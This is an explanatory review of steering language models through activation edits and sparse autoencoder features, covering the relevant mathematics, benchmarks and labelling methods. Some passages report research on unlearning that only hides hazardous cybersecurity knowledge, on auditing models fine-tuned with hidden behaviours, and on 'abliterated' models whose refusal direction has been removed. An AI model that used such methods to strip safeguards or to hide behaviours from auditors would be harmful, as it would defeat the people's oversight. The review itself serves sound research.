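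Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, searched publicly available models for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge that various unlearning methods had trained them to forget. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) gives the main figures. On a multiple-choice test, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

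The study found that the training had hidden the answers in two broad ways. Some methods made the model disrupt its own computation whenever the text concerned cybersecurity. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the final layer. In several models, undoing a small part of the change brought some of the answers back. The study shows that the usual test greatly overstates how much most of these models have forgotten. It does not show that all of them could still help with an attack, because ranking a correct answer above three wrong ones is easier than producing it unaided.

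Internal tests can also be misleading. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports an experiment on models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. Copying activations from the original model into an unlearned one restored most of its accuracy, but the copied activations could have contained the answers. A control avoided this problem by using a correction computed from the unlearned model alone. This correction recovered part of the lost accuracy, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The unlearned models had therefore kept some of the knowledge, and the amount varied with the unlearning method.

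This is evidence against relying on ordinary fine-tuning to delete things from a model. But activation edits don't delete anything either, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

Even while an edit is active, it may block only one of several routes to the same answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that models usually recall a fact through several paths. According to 凤凰网, removing a fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. An edit that does block a fact can still leave the model giving a plausible wrong answer. When they intervened on the neurons used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer.

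Developers who want to remove knowledge permanently still have to change the weights, and research on the model's internals can help them choose which ones. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing which components to train and found that the choice greatly affects how robust the unlearning is.

### Examining an edit before using it

Before anyone uses the edited model, a developer can inspect an edit to its representations in ways that a LoRA update doesn't allow. If the edit steers with an SAE feature, they can read the feature's label, look at the passages on which it is most active, and see which words its direction makes more probable. If it uses a difference in means, they can read the two sets of texts that produced it. Those texts may need careful preparation. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) rewrites each hazardous question as a harmless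 one on the same technical subject, with similar structure, length and complexity, so that the contrast between the two sets reflects the question's intent rather than its topic.

Many steering methods give up part of this advantage by choosing features for their effect on a benchmark. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) does so openly. It has Google's Gemma 2 2B answer questions and calculates how closely each SAE feature's activation correlates with whether the answer is right. It then takes the feature with the highest correlation at each layer and adds its direction while the model writes its answer, at a strength equal to the feature's average activation on correct answers. One version of the method also tests these features and keeps only those that raise the score. This test shows that adding a feature causes the score to rise, but the reason may have nothing to do with the feature's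 label. Selecting features by their effect on a benchmark therefore risks finding a shortcut, as does fine-tuning on the benchmark.

In tests by Cho and colleagues, steering and fine-tuning reached about the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but only steering let the developer see which features the method picked. On multiple-choice tests, it picked many features connected with structured output, which suggests that some of the improvement came from giving answers in the expected format. Two other results fit this reading. Features chosen on MMLU also helped on a harder test in the same format, while steering barely changed scores on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers.

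People can also inspect a fine-tuned model after training. 凤凰网 describes a test in which Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, audit 68 LoRA updates, 58 of which had taught a model some hidden behaviour. When Claude could only read the model's outputs, it identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of audits. This rose to 61% when it could also push the model further along the direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most, and to 75% when it had readings from the neurons as well. Claude also graded the answers, using descriptions of what each model had been trained to do, which a real auditor would not have. Still, the results show that fine-tuning leaves traces that an auditor can read. With an edit, people can examine the change before making it, when it is easy to choose a different one.

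Inspecting a single feature is quick, but following its effects through the rest of the model takes longer. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread report that even short conversations can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or exact wording and are irrelevant to safety. They tried averaging the activations over each turn to leave fewer to read. Hewitt showed that a direction can also have different effects at different strengths.

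### Adjusting an edit or taking it out

Goodfire, which was selling tools for steering with features, made the most detailed commercial case for the method in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a November 2024 post. It argues that fine-tuning effectively means training a new model, which takes skill, time and money, while changing a feature is as easy as testing a new prompt. A business with ten groups of customers could keep one model and make its answers more concise for some groups and more technical for others. A customer service system could offer bigger discounts when a feature indicates an angry customer.

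Goodfire's post charts how the length of answers changes with the strength of a conciseness feature, but it does not compare the result with a fine-tuned model or check whether the answers stay correct. By February 2026, the company had deprecated its SAE demonstration and the accompanying API. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, still lets visitors steer several open models using features or their own vectors, and adjust the strength of the steering.

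A developer can withdraw an activation edit by removing its code and adjust it by changing one number. LoRA is similarly flexible, since a developer can remove its addition to the weights, scale it up or down, or load a different version for each customer. Full fine-tuning is reversible too if the developer kept a copy of the original weights. Activation edits give finer control than either method while the model is running, because a developer can apply one to a single sentence.

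Reversal is much harder without the original weights, and a new activation edit may not help. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off hidden behaviours that other people had trained into 16 models. A direction that an earlier study had used to detect such behaviour worked no better than random directions. No single steering edit disabled the behaviour across a whole family of models without breaking them. Steering partly repaired the Llama model trained on risky financial data, but this required access to the model from before that training. Adding an honesty vector taken from the earlier model cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

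A fixed edit also becomes harder to undo once someone writes it into the weights, for instance as a bias. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has removed the direction involved in refusing requests. A person who downloads one of these models receives only the altered weights, so they can't turn the edit down and have no simple way to check whether the uploader changed anything else.

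Using an edit at run time requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models generally don't give their customers. Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, but they could not save copies of the model during training or change its activations. Developers who depend on such a service are limited to prompting and whatever fine-tuning the company offers, so they can't benefit from the other advantages of editing.

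### How much data and work an edit needs

In its post, Goodfire calls feature steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". That describes the last step, in which a developer picks a feature from an existing list. Before that, someone has to train the SAE and get its features labelled.

An SAE can be large. The one Kazei used on Qwen3-1.7B has one matrix to calculate how active each feature is and another to hold the feature directions. Together they contain about 134 million trained parameters for a single layer, about 4,000 times as many as a rank-8 LoRA update to a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. Training an SAE is easier to justify for someone who expects to make many different edits than for a developer with a new model and a single behaviour to change. Public collections of SAEs exist for some open models, including the Gemma model that Cho and colleagues used. Training an SAE well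 also takes judgement, and *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford blog post, discusses the complaint that it is "more art than science".

Choosing a feature may take data as well. Cho and colleagues used about 4,000 questions for MMLU, and 108 for HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. They needed to know which answers were right, as they would have for fine-tuning. The difference in means in Wu and colleagues' benchmark needed no SAE and only 144 texts per concept, so it probably takes less data and computation than SAE steering.

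Editing through single neurons may require even less work. Each MLP neuron already has its own direction, the vector it adds to the residual stream when active, so no training is needed to find one. The main objection has been that neurons respond to unrelated things, but Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active on questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics share only the answer "John", which the neuron makes more probable in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods.

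Several other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE features. At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them well. Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can study networks directly, without first untangling them with an SAE. If they are right, there is less reason to train an SAE before editing activations, which strengthens the economic case for editing.

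Steering may also disturb a model less than fine-tuning does. Of the MMLU answers that Cho and colleagues' edit changed, 21% went from right to wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. But Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so these figures can't show conclusively that steering is less disruptive. Goodfire itself advises fine-tuning when a model needs new knowledge, because a feature can only draw on what the model has already learned.

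Prompting takes fewer resources than editing or fine-tuning and shares most of the advantages claimed for edits. Anyone can read a prompt before using it, change a word or delete it, and prompts work on closed models. Goodfire replies that developers soon find that each change to a prompt improves one thing and breaks another. The company also argues that a feature can be adjusted on a continuous scale, while a prompt can only ask for a concise answer or not, but this overstates the contrast because a prompt can ask for fifty words or two hundred. The case for editing is stronger where a prompt fails to produce the behaviour at all, or where users keep persuading the model to ignore the prompt.

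### Which reasons depend on the label

People who edit a model's activations can remove the edit, change its strength or apply it only to certain requests. They can do this whether the vector they use comes from an SAE, a neuron or a comparison of two sets of texts, and even if the vector is mislabeled or has no label. In every case, they need access to the model's activations.

A developer can claim that an edit changes a known concept, and hope to avoid the uncertainty about what a model learns from examples, only if they can trust the concept's label. With an SAE feature, needing less data also depends on the label, because a developer who can't trust it has to test candidate features on real prompts. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers compared three features for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" All three seemed from their standard descriptions to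 be about blue, but one was more general. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model's answer on a given prompt, so a random choice would be right between a fifth and a third of the time.

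## How an edit through a sparse autoencoder works

Once a developer has chosen a feature, the SAE's encoder turns the activation into a list of feature values. The developer changes one of those values, and the decoder turns the altered list back into an activation. Extra code then adds back whatever part of the original activation the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the model continues running from the result. Together, these steps add a multiple of one vector to the original activation.

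### From an activation to feature values and back

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the type of SAE behind several of the steering experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models. Its encoder computes the feature values $f$ from the activation $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

For each feature $i$, the encoder multiplies $h$ by one row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a bias. JumpReLU keeps the result if it is above that feature's threshold $\theta_i$ and otherwise replaces it with 0.

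The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The reconstruction error is $e = h - \hat h$.

Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which sets negative numbers to 0 and keeps all positive ones. But the encoder often computes a small positive number when a feature's concept is absent. Lowering the bias removes these false positives but also makes every true reading too small. If the bias drops by 0.4, a reading of 1.5 becomes 1.1. A threshold of 0.4 removes the same false positives without changing the 1.5.

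Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser and less accurate reconstruction. Many earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the feature values instead of their number, which biases those values downward. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and a true value $v$, the loss $(v - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = v - \lambda/2$.

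Counting features makes the thresholds harder to train. A tiny change to a threshold usually switches no feature on or off, so the loss has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the average loss from cases where the encoder's number is very close to the threshold. In those cases, raising the threshold would switch the feature off, which removes $\lambda$ from the loss but increases the reconstruction error. Training raises the threshold if $\lambda$ is larger than the increase in error and lowers it if $\lambda$ is smaller.

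### What clamping adds to the activation

Suppose a developer clamps feature $j$ to the value $a$ and leaves every other feature as it was. The decoder's output changes only in the term for feature $j$, from $f_j d_j$ to $a\,d_j$. With the error added back, the new activation is

$$h' = \hat h + (a - f_j)\,d_j + e = h + (a - f_j)\,d_j$$

because $\hat h + e$ is just $h$. The decoder's bias and all the other features have dropped out. What remains is a steering vector, $d_j$, at a strength equal to the clamped value minus the feature's current value.

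Most features are inactive on most tokens, and on tokens where feature $j$ is inactive, the edit adds exactly $a\,d_j$. A developer who always wants to add that amount can therefore keep only that vector and run the model without the SAE. For the same reason, a poor overall reconstruction doesn't by itself spoil an edit if the direction $d_j$ is good.

An example in two dimensions shows the whole procedure. Let the activation be (2, 1), and let the SAE have three features with these decoder directions, each of length 1:

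- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (0, 1)
- feature 3: (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, with biases of −0.5, −0.5 and −1.7 and a threshold of 0.4 for each feature. The encoder then computes 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The last number is below the threshold, so the feature values are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With a decoder bias of zero, the reconstruction is (1.5, 0.5) and the error is (0.5, 0.5).

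Clamping feature 3 to 5 makes the decoder add 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the reconstruction, which becomes (4.5, 4.5). Adding back the error gives (5, 5). The formula gives the same result directly, since (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5).

The developer changed only feature 3's value, but the activation moved 3 units along feature 1's direction and 4 along feature 2's. The activation's length also rose from 2.24 to 7.07. If the encoder processed the edited activation, it would give feature values of 4.5, 4.5 and 5.3, so features 1 and 2 would also look strongly active. The later layers receive only the edited activation, not the feature values, so nothing in their input shows that the developer meant to change feature 3 alone.

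Feature 3 overlaps heavily with the other two because three directions have to share two dimensions. In a real model, most pairs of directions are much closer to perpendicular, except those for related concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the directions closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks. Turning up the bridge feature therefore also moves the activation some way along their directions.

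### What goes missing without the error

Some researchers pass the altered reconstruction to the next layer without restoring the error. The activation then becomes

$$h' = h - e + (a - f_j)\,d_j$$

which makes two changes at once. In the example, clamping feature 3 to 5 would give (4.5, 4.5) instead of (5, 5). Even if the developer left every feature value alone, the activation would still change from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5).

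A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can leave out much of the original activation. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) notes that models predict text substantially worse when they run on the reconstruction alone. If a model gives a worse answer when it runs on an edited reconstruction, a researcher can't tell whether the edit or the missing information is responsible without also testing the model on the unedited reconstruction.

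*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction as a common kind of SAE edit, but instead adds the decoder direction directly to the activation. Templeton and colleagues, like Jørgensen and Hansen, decode the altered features but add back the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

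Adding the error back preserves information that the SAE missed, but the edit cannot change that information. If the SAE captured only part of a concept, switching off the feature removes only that part.

### Clamping, adding and ablating

The effects of the three operations differ mainly when the feature is active. In the example, feature 1 has a value of 1.5, and the activation extends 2 units along its direction.

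| Edit to feature 1 | Vector added | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 times its direction | $5\,d_1$ | (7, 1) |
| Clamp it to 5 | $3.5\,d_1$ | (5.5, 1) |
| Clamp it to 0 (zero-ablation) | $-1.5\,d_1$ | (0.5, 1) |
| Clamp it to its average value, say 0.3 (mean-ablation) | $-1.2\,d_1$ | (0.8, 1) |
| Remove everything along its direction | $-2\,d_1$ | (0, 1) |

Adding raises a feature by the same amount on every token. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do SAE research, defines feature steering this way. Clamping sets the feature to the same value on every token, so clamping to 5 weakens the feature by 3 wherever its value was 8. Because the change varies from token to token, a developer can't store a clamp as a bias, as they can with a fixed steering vector.

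A developer can also clamp a feature to a negative value, although the encoder never produces one. Templeton and colleagues did this in Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature that is active on errors in code. When they clamped the feature to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. Clamping the same feature to a large positive value on correct code made the model produce a false error message.

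Zero-ablation has no effect where a feature is inactive, but removing the feature's whole direction still changes the activation, because it subtracts the activation's entire component along $d_j$, whatever the feature's value. In the example, feature 3 has a value of 0, but the activation has a component of 2 along its direction. Removing that direction turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). *AbsTopK* (2025) applies this operation at every layer so that later layers can't add the direction back.

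*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses both zero-ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero, and mean-ablation, which sets it to its average. Zero is a natural baseline for a feature that is usually inactive. If a feature is active on most of a task's prompts, zero may be an unusual value, and mean-ablation better shows what happens when the feature stops distinguishing between prompts.

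### One feature or several

Edits to several features at the same layer simply add up. If the developer clamps each feature $j$ in a chosen set to a value $a_j$, the activation becomes

$$h' = h + \sum_j (a_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

A developer might edit several features at once because larger SAEs tend to divide a concept into more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with about a million features, two in one with 4 million, and eleven in one with 34 million. Steering with only one of the eleven might bring in a narrower topic than the developer intended. But their directions probably overlap, so steering with all eleven can change the model's activations much more than steering with any single one.

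### Which layer and which tokens

An SAE reconstructs the activations of one layer of a model, so SAE features are available only for layers that have a trained SAE. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports no SAE results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because no suitable public SAE existed.

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, in the second half of the model, then tried it on layer 17 to see whether it worked there too. Wu and colleagues used layers 20 and 31 of the same model. A direction can also be applied at a layer other than the one it came from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* takes directions from the SAE's layer and tests them at several others.

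Templeton and colleagues apply their edits at every token, including those in the user's prompt. This changes how the model processes the question as well as how it writes the answer, because attention passes information from the edited tokens to later ones. Cho and colleagues steer only while the model writes its answer, and Kazei's refusal edit applies only at the end of the prompt.

Researchers must decide separately whether to edit the first token. Many models begin every text with a special marker token, and some SAE features have very large values there. Jørgensen and Hansen edit this token along with the rest, while *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* leaves it unchanged. Two experiments can therefore use the same feature and nominal strength but make different edits.

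### How strong to make the edit

Templeton and colleagues measured the strength of an edit in multiples of the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data. They usually tried multiples between −10 and 10, and typically had to go beyond the range seen in training to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, so a single feature has to make up for the others. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

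The right strength also differs between features. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths from 100 to 575 for each feature and generated 20 answers at each, for a total of 400 answers per feature. They chose the strength using a score that combined fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

At the other extreme, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* adds or subtracts only a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's value, at the last token of the prompt. Half the difference between the two results, divided by the step size, estimates how sensitive the model is to the feature near its normal operation. An edit at ten times the maximum is a more practical test of whether the feature can push the model into some behaviour at all, and a feature could pass either test and fail the other.

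### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration of the method, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues edited a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in both text and images. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

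Anthropic then let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, says that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked the model for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

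Anthropic contrasted the edit with both prompting and fine-tuning, calling it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That description is fair at the chosen layer, where the edit shifts the activation along one direction. But the effect on the model's answers was broad, and it mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to most questions, whether or not the bridge was relevant.

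*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects instead that the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the feature also activates more weakly on other landmarks and similar bridges. But setting the feature to ten times its maximum activation takes it far outside the range from which anyone could have labelled it. The evidence that the label still holds at that strength is that the model's answers keep returning to the bridge.

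Templeton and colleagues compared steering with seven of their SAE features to steering with differences in means, each taken from only a few example texts. The two methods worked about equally well in two cases, and only the feature was useful in the other five. But the team had picked all seven cases because steering with the feature already worked, and they expected that more examples might let the simpler method match or beat it. The demonstration therefore didn't show that SAE features make better steering vectors than simpler methods.

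### SAE-targeted steering

A feature's direction may be good for reconstructing activations without being the best one for producing the feature's concept in the output. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives two examples from Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years, not months. A year usually follows such a date, so the direction seems to act in later layers as a signal that a month has just appeared. Another feature is active on the word "say", and steering with it made the model write "Hello".

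Chalnev and colleagues therefore measured how each direction changes the text. They had the model write many short passages with and without a steering vector, then ran both sets back through the model and the SAE encoder. Subtracting the average feature values on the unsteered text from those on the steered text gives an effect vector $y$ with one entry per feature. They did this for all 16,384 features in an SAE, using 896 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, or about 470 million tokens in total.

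They then collected 50,000 steering vectors, taken from a larger SAE at the same layer, along with their effects. To these they fitted a linear map that predicts the effects of a steering vector $v$:

$$\hat y = vM + b$$

Column $j$ of $M$, written $M_j$, determines how strongly a steering vector is expected to raise feature $j$. Among all vectors of length 1, the one with the largest predicted effect on that feature points along $M_j$. The term $b$ captures the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the direction. SAE-targeted steering uses the first direction and subtracts the one that would add to those general changes:

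$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

The method then rescales the vector to length 1. It uses the SAE differently than clamping does. The SAE serves to specify the target and measure the effects, but the steering vector comes from the fitted map.

Chalnev and colleagues explain that the data partly accounts for the effects of $s$ on features other than $j$, although the formula appears to ignore them. They set each vector's strength so that the model's average loss on text rose by 0.5, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 39%. A direction that disrupts many features reaches this limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on any one feature is small. This biases the fitted map towards less disruptive directions. They also used the pseudoinverse of $M$ to solve for a vector that would raise the target and leave everything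 else unchanged. This method scored 0.12 on average, compared with 0.36 for the formula above.

These scores come from nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. The model continued the words "I think", and GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation for how well it met the goal and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, each rescaled from 0 to 1. On Gemma 2 2B, SAE-targeted steering scored best on seven topics. For London, the corrected vector scored 0.54, compared with 0.006 for the feature's own direction. On Gemma 2 9B the advantage was smaller, and a difference in means scored higher than SAE-targeted steering on four topics.

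Some of the improvement in coherence may come from a bias in the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Steering with only the subtracted term raised the coherence score but filled the text with proper nouns, and GPT-4o-mini may score such text higher. The tests also used models without instruction tuning, so they don't show how the method affects a chatbot's answers.

### Feature Guided Activation Additions

SAE-targeted steering still needs somebody to pick one target feature, and an SAE may not have a feature for the concept. Chalnev and colleagues found no feature for London alone in Gemma 2 9B and had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose the combination automatically in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*.

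Their method uses example texts, as a difference in means does, but compares feature values instead of raw activations. For love, the wanted examples include "You're my everything" and the unwanted ones include "You mean nothing to me". The method averages each feature's value over each set and takes the difference between the two averages. It discards features that are active more than 1% of the time, because they tend to have the largest differences without being specific to the topic. It also discards features that are most active on the marker at the start of the text. Of the remaining features, it keeps the few with the largest differences.

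These form a target vector $t$ with one entry per feature. Soo and colleagues convert it into a steering vector using the map that Chalnev and colleagues had fitted:

$$s = \frac{Mt}{\lVert Mt\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

If $t$ contains only feature $j$, this is the same vector as in SAE-targeted steering, up to its length.

Soo and colleagues also tried suppressing some features, but this often made the results worse. When the goal was praise, the features that marked wanted examples were mostly about encouragement and approval, while those that marked unwanted examples were a mixture that included crime, humour and possessive pronouns. Suppressing this mixture may remove things that ordinary sentences need.

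They tested four methods on the same nine topics and two models, with these average scores:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's own decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The unmodified decoder direction performed worst on both models, behind a method that needs no SAE. In these tests, the features worked better for specifying an edit's intended effect than as vectors to add.

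Feature Guided Activation Additions has a less secure lead. It scored best on eight of the nine topics in the smaller model but only four in the larger one. Soo and colleagues also chose how many features to keep, from one to eight, by testing each number on the same topics they used for the comparison, which gives their method an advantage.

Both corrections also lose some of the convenience that made SAE features attractive. Feature Guided Activation Additions needs contrasting texts for every concept, as a difference in means does. Both corrections need a fitted map for the layer where they steer, and Soo and colleagues worked only at layer 12 because it was the only layer with public maps for these models.

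## Finding a feature that does what its label says

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates the feature, but steering depends on how the feature's decoder direction affects the later layers. These can differ. For example, when Chalnev and colleagues steered with a month feature, the model wrote years.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give another example, from Gemma 2 2B, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. One feature in layer 8 is strongly active on the word "primary". They turned it up while the model continued the words "She saw a". They saw no steering effect at low and medium strengths, and at a high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature whose direction promotes the word "hair" worked much better. With that feature turned up, the model wrote a sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

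*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found the same problem in models trained on artificial languages. The SAEs learned features with recognisable meanings, but changing those features did not have the intended effects.

### How features get their labels

Most labels come from a procedure that researchers first used on neurons. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that Anthropic adapted it to SAEs in 2023 by collecting the texts on which a feature is most active and asking a language model to summarise them. For each feature, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. Researchers score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

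This procedure probably favours single words over abstract concepts, because highlighting draws attention to individual tokens and 32 tokens is only a sentence or two. The 2024 paper says the procedure will probably miss features that depend on longer contexts. For example, a feature that tracks whether a speaker is being evasive might be impossible to recognise from such short excerpts. Human raters may also miss abstract features. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters read the 20 most strongly activating examples for each feature, along with some weaker ones, and the paper warns that they might have missed more abstract features.

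Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature's label is about web development instructions, but the feature responds to code in the programming language Dart. New texts written to fit these labels did not activate the features.

A simple test like that would catch many bad labels, but *SAGE* (2025) notes that methods that write a label in one pass often skip it. These methods also miss features that respond to several unrelated patterns. *SAGE* instead has an AI agent propose several explanations, test them on the SAE and revise them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) passes on the advice to treat automatic labels only as hypotheses.

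A label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active may still be wrong about the feature's effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore also writes labels from the words that a feature's direction promotes, and from the words whose scores change when the feature is turned up. For one Gemma feature, these labels and the ordinary one, based on the feature's activity, all mentioned genres of storytelling or entertainment. When the labels agree like this, there is more reason to expect that steering with the feature will have the effect they describe.

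Researchers can also start from a concept or behaviour and look for features whose activity goes with it. Cho and colleagues did this with correct answers, and Jørgensen and Hansen did it with the help of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This method finds only what somebody thought to look for, and it still relies on correlation.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues score how closely a feature is tied to the words that activate it and, separately, to the words it makes the model write. Both scores start from the logit lens, which skips the layers after the feature and multiplies the feature's decoder direction directly by the matrix the model uses after its last layer to score tokens. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list $L$.

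For the input score, they collect the set $T$ of tokens that most strongly activate the feature and calculate what share of them appear in $L$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they turn the feature up sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token in $L$ that now ranks highest among the possible next tokens. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

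$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A token at rank $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, so $p$ is already tiny by the time the rank is low enough to reduce the formula's first factor noticeably. The output score is therefore close to the probability of the most likely token in the list after the push. The score was 0.81 for the hair feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

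Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often made the model write a word that commonly accompanies the one in the feature's label. For example, turning up a "contact" feature produced "lenses".

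They then took the features that Wu and colleagues had used in AXBENCH and dropped those with low output scores. The benchmark rates each answer from 0 to 2, combining fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
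| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own run scored well above those figures before any filtering, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the AI judge is inconsistent. Filtering itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

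Filtering also changes which concepts count towards the average. The benchmark assigns one feature to each concept at each layer, so dropping a feature drops its concept too. It is therefore unfair to compare the filtered score with other methods' scores on the full set of concepts. The filter helps identify the concepts that SAE steering handles well, but a developer who needs one of the others still has no working feature.

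The output score may have its own bias towards single words, because a feature passes by making one of 20 particular tokens likely to come next. A feature for politeness could change a whole answer without doing that. The score could also miss features whose effects depend on the layers that the logit lens skips.

### Whether features with better labels steer better

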